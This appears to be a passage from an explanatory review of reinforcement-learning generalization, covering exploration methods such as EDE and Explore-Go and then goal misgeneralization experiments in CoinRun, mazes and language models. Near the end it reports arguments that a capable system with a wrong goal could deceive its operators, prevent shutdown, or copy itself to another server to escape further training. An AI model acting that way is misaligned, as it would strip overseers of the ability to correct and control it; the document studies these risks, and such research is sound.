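Visits are harder to count in a game with images, and the agent's uncertainty about a state has two sources. In the earlier Ninja example, the same starting arrangement was worth 7.9 on one level and 6.1 on another. An agent that can't tell which level it is in will stay unsure of the value no matter how often it returns. This is aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so exploring can reduce it. An exploration bonus for both kinds of uncertainty would bring back the noisy TV problem.

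Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), separates the two. Its network has five output heads, which start from different random weights and train on different batches. Each head predicts 200 quantiles of the return, which together describe how the return is distributed. EDE then calculates

reducible uncertainty = variance between heads, averaged over the quantiles

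irreducible uncertainty = variance between quantiles, after averaging over the heads

The table shows the calculation with only two heads and two quantiles.

| State (invented predictions) | Head 1 | Head 2 | Reducible | Irreducible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar start shared by two levels | 6.1 and 7.9 | 6.1 and 7.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar place | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 4 | 0 |

In the familiar state, the heads agree that the return could be high or low. In the unfamiliar one, each head is certain but they disagree, so more data should help. The agent chooses the action with the highest

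Q(s, a) + φ × √(reducible uncertainty)

On Procgen, 64 copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a different φ, from 18 down to about 0.5. Some copies therefore keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy, which keeps the replay buffer varied. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalized exploration (TEE).

### EDE's results on Procgen and Crafter

Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on 200 levels of each Procgen game. With each game's scores scaled to a common range, EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its mean score was similar to that of IDAAC, the strongest method in the earlier Procgen table, although they tuned EDE only on BigFish, while IDAAC was tuned on each game. The table shows some of EDE's best and worst games.

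| Game | PPO, new levels | IDAAC, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigFish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 23.3 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE scored 13.3 in Dodgeball, far above the best score of 4.2 in the comparison with ExpGen. But it underfitted in Miner, where it scored only 1.1 on its own training levels, and overfitted in Heist, where it learned the training levels fairly well but scored 1.5 on new ones. Jiang and colleagues say that Heist, Miner, Maze and Chaser require planning far ahead, which remains hard for algorithms that learn only values.

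Exploring with the total uncertainty gave much worse results than exploring with only the reducible part. Two older methods that don't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty did worse than plain DQN, although both explore well in Atari games. Removing TEE also lowered the score.

The Procgen results are weaker evidence about generalization than the grid results. In the grid, both agents were perfect on the training task, so any difference between them on new levels had to come from what else they had learned. In BigFish, EDE also beat IDAAC on the training levels, by 27.5 to 21.8, so some of its advantage on new levels may come from learning the game better. Jiang and colleagues accept that better learning of the game and better generalization can both contribute. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that in many Procgen games, those with higher training scores also had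 higher test scores.

They also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode.

| Method | Crafter score |
| --- | --- |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | 4.3% |
| PPO | 4.6% |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game | 10.0% |
| EDE | 11.7% |
| LSTM-SPCNN, a much larger specialised network | 12.1% |

EDE here was mostly Rainbow with a different exploration method, so better exploration probably explains most of the increase from 4.3% to 11.7%. But the agent never saw the same world twice, so it had no fixed set of levels to overfit, and the result mainly shows faster learning across many worlds. EDE's five heads made each training step on Procgen take about 2.5 times as long as QR-DQN's, though three heads worked about as well in a smaller test.

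### Extra states can bring wrong values

Visiting more states doesn't ensure the agent learns the right values for them. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 200 levels of Four Rooms, the small grid world described earlier, and added some random moves to its replay buffer. Its training return hardly changed, and its return on new levels rose slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate on average across all states in the training levels.

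This happens because DQN builds its targets from its own estimates. Suppose a random move takes the agent to a square in a side room, three moves from a goal worth 1. With γ = 0.9, that square is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the target for the random move should be 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. If the agent has never walked from that square to the goal, it might estimate the square's value at 0.3, which gives a target of 0.27.

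Such errors can undo part of the benefit. In the coloured cross, even wrong answers for the extra squares would break the link between colour and action. But the network might have to learn a new false rule to fit those answers, perhaps one that combines colour and position.

### Explore-Go starts each episode with exploration

*Explore-Go* (2024) introduced a method that adds states while keeping their values accurate, and Weltevrede and colleagues' paper develops the argument for it. The name reverses that of Go-Explore. Each training episode has three stages:

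1. Draw a random number of steps between 0 and K. In Four Rooms, K is 50 and episodes last at most 100 steps.
2. Explore for that many steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. Treat the place the agent has reached as the start of the episode, and train only on what happens from there.

The agent now follows its own policy from the side room towards the goal, so it learns how much reward to expect from that room. PPO can use this data too, because only the starting states have changed, but the designer has to train a second agent to do the exploring. TEE works only with algorithms such as DQN that can learn from other policies' data. Explore-Go doesn't explore at the start of test episodes.

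The table gives the results on unreachable levels. The last two tasks involve moving part of a simulated robot to a target. APPO is a version of PPO, and RAD is SAC with randomly cropped images.

| Task | Algorithm | Effect of Explore-Go on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured cross | PPO | Clear improvement |
| Four Rooms | DQN | Clear improvement |
| Four Rooms | PPO | Clear improvement, though training return was lower |
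| My Way Home, a first-person 3D maze | APPO | Clear improvement, with similar training return |
| Finger Turn and Reacher, from position data | SAC | Slight improvement that may be due to chance |
| Finger Turn, from images | RAD | Clear improvement |
| Reacher, from images | RAD | No clear improvement |

Weltevrede and colleagues counted the exploration steps as part of the training budget, so Explore-Go's agents had less data to learn from than the ordinary agents did. More data therefore can't explain the improvement.

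In Four Rooms, they also compared Explore-Go with two ways of making DQN explore more throughout training, TEE and a larger count bonus. TEE covered a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new levels. The larger bonus made the replay buffer more varied than ordinary DQN's, but its value estimates were no more accurate, and it also did worse than Explore-Go. Adding Explore-Go's exploration steps to its replay buffer increased its value error and lowered its return on new levels.

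Together, these results support the idea that accurate values matter as well as coverage, but Weltevrede and colleagues say the results don't fully isolate or prove a trade-off between the two. Each method changes several things at once, including which states the agent starts from and how often it sees them. The comparison also used TEE with a simple count bonus instead of EDE's estimate of reducible uncertainty, so it doesn't show that Explore-Go would beat the full EDE method.

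Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place. They expect the method to help with other kinds of task but have not shown it. They also chose tasks where generalization, rather than exploration, is hard, and did not study which way of exploring works best. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores poorly for 50 steps might never leave the first room, so the new starting states would add little.

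## Goal misgeneralization: definition, conditions and main experiments

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse can't learn from exploration or extra mazes whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or the corner. It can get better at navigating mazes, but it may then use that skill to reach the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that is trained to maximize a reward R and then placed in an environment that differs from training. They call it goal misgeneralization if the agent gets little reward there because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′, while still acting capably. R is the intended objective and R′ is the behavioral objective. For the mouse, R gives 1 at the cheese and R′ gives 1 at the corner.

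The requirement that the agent still acts capably excludes the overfitting mouse, which gets lost in new mazes. In slides on the paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with CoinRun. The agent's skills fail when they change the contrast of the images, but when they move the coin, the agent still plays well and runs past the coin. The word "appears" limits the definition to the agent's behaviour and leaves out what happens inside the network.

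Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it is not limited to reinforcement learning agents. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary of their paper, they define it as a failure in which a system's capabilities generalize successfully but its goal does not generalize as desired. They add in a follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that any learning system can fail this way if it learns a goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but stops being correlated with it later.

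The post also argues that the failure doesn't depend on a clear separation between training and testing. Whenever a system acts, its current situation is in effect a test, and everything it experienced before is its training. An agent that never stops learning can therefore misgeneralize too, although it may get a chance to correct itself.

### The idea came from work on inner alignment

The distinction between failing skills and a wrong goal predates the experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difference between what training has optimized a system to do and what the system itself optimizes for. Training searches through possible network weights for ones that score well. The resulting network might also search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best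 one by some internal objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

The training objective may differ from what the programmers want, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. The network's internal objective may also differ from the training objective, which they call the inner alignment problem. A network is pseudo-aligned if its internal objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere.

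Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze task with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the door, or it might navigate just as reliably to a red object. In the second case, they say, the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

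Langosco and colleagues kept this scenario but dropped the internal search. They point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without it, and that their experiments don't show any agent searching through plans. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), which announced the first results, called the problem an objective robustness failure. The later paper adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

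### Comparing a goal with a simple rule

The phrase "appears to optimize" needs a test for when it applies, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Langosco and colleagues took their test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system saw and did. One explanation treats the system as an agent, which has a goal R and mostly takes the best actions for it. The other treats it as a device, d, which follows a rule from what it sees to what it does. Each explanation averages over all the goals or rules it allows:

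p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior, the weight each goal or rule has before anyone sees the behaviour. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent|τ) = p_agt(τ)/(p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Suppose a mouse makes ten moves in a maze of 400 squares, and at each step exactly one of the four possible moves is best for its goal. The agent explanation allows for mistakes by assuming that the mouse makes the best move with probability 1 − ε, where every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability that all ten moves are best is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over those values. If each of the 400 squares is equally likely to be the goal, this goal contributes 1/11 × 1/400, or 1/4,400, to p_agt.

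Now suppose the mouse sees an open square ahead every time and, under the device explanation, every set of probabilities for its four responses is equally likely. A device then makes ten moves to the right with probability 1/286, about 15 times 1/4,400. It makes a particular sequence of five moves up and five to the right with probability 1/72,072, about one-sixteenth of 1/4,400. A straight run therefore looks like a simple rule, while a winding route that leads efficiently to one square looks like a goal, at least if we count only that goal.

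Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving among four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. Lower numbers in the table mean a better explanation, and an explanation whose number is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Movement | −ln p, device | −ln p, agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
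| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The short rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the wall-follower's moves much better than the goal of avoiding walls does. The wall-follower is useful for judging the test because an observer might well think it has that goal.

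### The test on a lost policy and a misdirected one

Langosco and colleagues applied the test in a 20 × 20 grid and treated every accessible square as a possible goal. The device could see only what kind of square lay ahead in the direction of its last move.

| Behaviour | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
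| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one path and moves randomly elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the lost policy from the other three, but it gives the successful policy and the misdirected one the same probability. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires both that the policy's test reward is low and that p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation can identify the likely goal, since the probability of each R after seeing τ is proportional to p(τ|R) η(R).

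These trajectories came from scripted policies, not trained networks. The misdirected policy was scripted to take the shortest path to the old goal, so the experiment shows only that the formula classifies clear cases correctly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had also tried their method only in small grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to choose a useful prior over objectives and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They judged their trained agents' goals from the agents' behavior.

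### Two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a change.
2. Some proxy goal correlates with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it in the new environment.

Without the first condition, the agent tends to memorise action sequences and fails by getting lost. Without the second, only the intended goal would earn the agent high reward in training. Because of the first condition, fixing overfitting can expose goal misgeneralization, as when the overfitting mouse trains on thousands more mazes with the cheese in the corner.

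Langosco and colleagues call both conditions weak, because most real tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. When both conditions hold, the goal the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, meaning their tendency to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well.

They expect an agent to prefer a proxy that is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. Their analogy is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who care about food and love. A person gets feedback from a meal within minutes, while any effect on their number of descendants takes decades to appear. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar analogy and warn that it doesn't hold up under close scrutiny.

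### Moving the coin

In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on altered Procgen games, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps unless they state otherwise. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network, trained on just 16,000 CoinRun levels, performed almost as well on new levels as on its training levels.

In CoinRun, the coin was in its usual place at the right end of every training level. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

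They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing 2% of the levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure. A reader, adamShimi, commented on the 2021 announcement by jbkjr and Langosco and estimated the drop at about a factor of three. adamShimi also noticed that more agents died or got stuck as the share of randomized levels rose, and suggested that these agents had learned something more complicated than running right but were not yet good at it.

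Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have. The coin therefore had a little influence on the agent's behaviour, in addition to the agent's tendency to run to the end.

Shah and colleagues also moved the coin. In a milder change, they trained one agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. In their videos, this agent collects the coin wherever it is, though they say they picked the clips. Running right was still a good guide to the coin during training, but the agent learned the intended goal anyway, which shows that a correlated proxy is not enough to cause the failure.

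### Cheese, gems and keys

Agents relied on location more persistently in the maze game. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the training region in the upper right corner where the cheese could appear, from a single square to a region of size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers because going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

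In a second maze experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that location gave no clue. In the test, the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. A later retest, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this preference can change with the random seed.

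Whether choosing the gem is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow objects, it did well. The reward was correct on every training level but contained no information about which of the two features mattered.

Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key to earn a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so it could use only half of them.

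The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward for no benefit. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode there. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this goal partly because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests did.

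This case differs from the others because the agent needs keys to reach the intended goal of opening chests. It learned to collect more keys than it needed. adamShimi suggested another description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent opens the chests after collecting the keys when the inventory doesn't distract it.

### A permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of each level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through each time, which suggests it was just moving right.

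They also examined the agent's value function. PPO uses it to train the policy but not to choose actions, so the value function and the policy can be inconsistent. Across 950 images, the value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the value estimate peaked just beforehand.

| Part of the agent | Goal that fits its output |
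| --- | --- |
| Reward function | Reach the coin |
| Value function | Reach the wall |
| Policy | Move right |

If the policy had followed the value function, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the value function had learned the right one.

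An earlier interpretability test on a CoinRun network gave less clear evidence. It used a tool that estimates how much each part of the screen adds to the network's predicted value. The tool marked the coin as valuable on ordinary levels but generally not on levels where the coin had moved. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's post that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, so the levels differed in more than the coin's position. The permeable wall experiment is better evidence because it changes only one thing and gave the same result all 114 times.

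### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues' coloured-spheres agent, described earlier, kept following its partner even when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. During training, the partner was an expert that sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, but until it did, following it earned the same reward as knowing the correct order.

This is a strong example for two reasons. The agent could observe its rewards, so each penalty showed it that the last sphere was wrong, and in principle it could have stopped following. The researchers also found the failure in an existing project on how agents learn from one another, rather than building the task to produce it.

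Shah and colleagues also showed goal misgeneralization in a grid game where the agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it. A shield cancels the penalty and destroys the monster. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes and another on 100-step episodes, then ran both for 200 steps. Once all the monsters were gone, the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields, while the other switched almost entirely to apples. Monsters are nearly always around in short episodes, so collecting shields is a good policy throughout. The longer episodes also included time after the monsters were gone, when shields are useless and only apples earn reward.

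The researchers had to change the game several times to get this result. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so they made the monsters faster. In another version, the agent never learned to plan a path. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in an unadjusted game.

In a third example, the agent learns continually and gets reward for chopping trees. It learns to chop as fast as possible and wipes out the trees, although it would earn more by leaving some to regrow. The trees eventually come back and the agent recovers, which it could not do if the trees were gone permanently.

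### Which language model examples are demonstrated

Shah and colleagues' examples with language models range from a working demonstration to speculation.

| Example | What happened | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating expressions | Gopher, a DeepMind model, asked redundant questions | Demonstrated |
| Harmful answers | InstructGPT explained how to rob a grocery store | Real behaviour, but perhaps not goal misgeneralization |
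| Summarizing essays without news facts | The model sometimes made up facts | Tried, but too erratic to count |
| Escaping further training | A system copies itself to another server | Conjectured |

Gopher learned its task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The researchers wanted a task that required gathering information, to see whether the model would come to treat asking questions as worthwhile in itself. The experiment worked immediately, but it tested only one model on one task.

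InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on people's ratings, is harder to classify. A detailed answer on robbing a shop looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal, because its training was meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. The model's developers, when asked by Shah and colleagues, guessed that some raters would have given such answers high scores and others low ones.

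Their proposed test is to ask how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If the raters would have preferred that, the reward was right and the model learned the wrong goal. If not, the reward itself favoured the harmful answer. The researchers expect this question to get harder as systems become more complicated, because someone has to work out what the reward would have been for an answer the model never gave.

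The researchers left the failed example, summarizing essays, out of the paper. They had predicted that a model trained on news might learn that stating facts is important and then invent some for an essay that had none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but its behaviour looked more like general confusion than competent pursuit of a goal.

### Is it a goal or a habit?

"Always move right" sounds more like a habit than a goal. In the discussion under *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, one reader argued that the examples are capability failures, because the agent fails when the environment suddenly changes and it has no way to learn about the change. The same reader found it awkward to speak of goals in language models at all.

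The objection has some force for CoinRun, where the agent gets no sign during the episode that it should now look for the coin. It is weaker for the agent with the misleading partner, which saw its penalties during the episode. The label also affects what a designer does next. More practice at jumping over enemies would fix a lack of skill, but the CoinRun agent would still run past the coin, and would do so more reliably.

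*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* makes a different objection, arguing that the term poorly describes two distinct failures, especially the second. In the first, an AI pursues a distorted concept of happiness. In the second, an AI has no such concept and made people happy in training only because several unrelated drives happened to balance. Similarly, a primate that invents condoms is not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because it never had one. The first AI needs a better concept, while the second needs to pursue one concept in the first place.

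Several replies defend the term as a description of behaviour. Steven Byrnes reads "generalization" as whatever an agent does in situations where it has had no training, and "mis" as the programmer's judgement of that behaviour. Another reader compares the CoinRun agent to an image classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. We can say that the classifier has learned "snow" without supposing that it wants anything. One of the researchers who proposed the definition in Langosco et al. agreed that it is flawed in many ways, but knew of no alternative with smaller flaws. One flaw is that an agent might have a goal about things outside its training environment, which no reward on the states of that environment could express.

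Studying a network's internals can help settle how much its behaviour resembles pursuing a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes chosen because the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, so "it goes to the corner" is too simple a description of this network.

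Its choice also depended on the maze. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the paths divide were enough to predict the choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after allowing for the number of steps to it, as if seeing cheese nearby made the mouse more likely to go to it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

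They also found 11 of 128 channels, about halfway through the network, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, which could not happen if the mouse were following a memorised list of moves.

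But researchers could not send the mouse everywhere, and it was harder to redirect the further the target lay from the path to the top right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network stand for a direction, such as "go up". These channels lead the mouse to the cheese when it is near the top right corner, but often lead to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse seems to combine a target that researchers can move with a persistent pull towards the top right, so neither "goal" nor "habit" fully describes what it does.

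### Does the answer depend on the prior?

Anyone who uses the agent and device test has to choose the prior, η, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is relative to an observer. They discuss the thermostat, for which "start heating when it is cold" is about as simple a description as "keep the room warm". They also mention the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. This network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. A system can therefore have a high probability of being an agent even if it doesn't plan.

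The starting odds often matter little. For the misdirected policy in the grid, the log probabilities of the two explanations differ by 15.9, which makes the agent explanation about 8 million times as probable. The starting odds would have to favour the device explanation by more than that to reverse the verdict. For the lost policy, starting odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of the agent explanation would make the two equally probable.

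The list of goals and rules has a larger effect. In another trial by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another.

| Explanation | −ln p |
| --- | --- |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |

The same movements look like those of a device if we assume that agents keep one goal, but like those of an agent if we allow agents to change goals. This choice would matter for Mini and colleagues' mouse, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The choice of which devices to consider raises a similar problem. If they include every possible computer program, then for any agent there is a device that imitates it, and describing the agent as a device adds at most the length of a program that interprets agents.

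*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that such measures only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) supports measuring how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. It models behaviour using the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the evidence. Its method may work with goals represented by neural networks. This could make the measure easier to compute, but someone would still have to choose which goals to consider.

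In practice, a researcher can judge a proposed goal by how well it predicts the agent's behavior. "Reach the wall" and "move right" fit the CoinRun agent equally well on ordinary levels, regardless of the prior assigned to each, but a test with a permeable wall distinguished between them. A goal that keeps predicting what an agent does in new situations helps researchers anticipate the agent's failures, even if another observer prefers to call the agent a device.

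### Why more skill can make it worse

An agent whose skills fail can cause accidents, but it doesn't steer towards any particular outcome. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous, because it can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The invented mice from the start show how misgeneralization can become more harmful. Suppose the empty corner now holds a trap that gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, while the cheese elsewhere still gives a reward of 1. The random mouse gets the cheese 15% of the time and reaches the corner 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.05. The overfitting mouse gets the cheese 20% of the time and reaches the corner 22% of the time, for an average of −0.02. The misgeneralizing mouse also gets the cheese 20% of the time but reaches the corner 76% of the time, for an average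 of −0.56. If further training made it better at reaching the corner, its average would fall again.

Skill does no such harm when the proxy and the intended goal still agree, or when pursuing the proxy is harmless, as in CoinRun, where the agent only fails to score. The experiments also don't show that goal misgeneralization is common. One commenter on the post concluded that agents keep their competence while pursuing a wrong goal only in odd circumstances. The person who replied agreed about the systems of the time but not about later ones, arguing that more general and competent systems will keep more of their skill when circumstances change.

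*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a system can understand what its designers meant without acting on it. For example, a language model can already explain why drugging people isn't what anyone means by making them happy. That knowledge helps only if training has connected it to what the system pursues, and a reward that gives both goals the same score doesn't make that connection.

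Langosco and colleagues cite arguments that a highly capable system with a wrong goal could deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because either would help it reach that goal. Shah and colleagues make a similar conjecture about a system that copies itself to another server. The copy would no longer receive corrections, so it would lack the protection that continual learning gave the tree-chopping agent. The experiments with mazes, coins and spheres show that a correct training reward can produce a capable agent that pursues something else, which is the starting point of these arguments, but they don't test the arguments themselves.

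## Which goal an agent learns when several fit the training reward

Two goals can earn the same reward in training, as the cheese and the corner do. Work on goal misgeneralization suggests that which one the agent learns then depends on how simple each goal is, how often it gives feedback, the network's architecture, the random seed and the order of training.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a discussion at a summer school, argues that agents tend to learn the simpler goal. A network with three weights can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. If a goal fixes one weight, the networks that have that goal form a surface. If it fixes two, they form only a line, which training is less likely to reach. "Go to the end of the level" presumably fixes fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so the CoinRun agent would tend to learn it.

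The write-up offers this as an untested guess. One reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The tree-chopping agent described earlier did start with the simple rule of chopping every tree, and only later left some standing. But the reward favoured the later rule, so that case doesn't show which goal an agent learns when the reward favours neither.

The evidence on feedback is also indirect. Langosco and colleagues' agent received more frequent feedback from keys than from chests, but keys and chests also differ in other ways. Two studies that each trained hundreds of agents provide better evidence on seeds and training order.

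### The colour channel behind the preference for the gem

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used over 1,000 agents to retest the finding that an agent trained to reach a yellow line prefers a yellow gem to a red line.

They found that the original test had favoured the gem, because shrinking the picture to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent sees made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes.

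Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random moves, so it was easy to tell a preference from a lack of skill. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, but others that differed only in their seed still preferred the gem.

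This happens because the network receives images as separate grids, or channels, of red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. The table shows what is visible in each channel against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line, the goal in training | Visible | Visible |
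| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, this agent can detect both objects and may go to the line, while an agent that relies on the red channel can't detect the line. Both channels work equally well in training, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary.

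To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but the relationship was weaker than the researchers had expected (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the shape as well.

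Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one like it.

These mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape, and real images rarely contain such pure colours. The effect of the seed is still a reason not to judge a training method by a single agent.

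### Goals from two stages of training

Brown and Young studied training order in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using the 8 × 8 mazes described in the first section. The 12 possible goal objects each had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, which brought the total to 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a distractor object, which earned no reward, in at least some of their training.

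Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which gives 276 possible pairs, with one test environment for each. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

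P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

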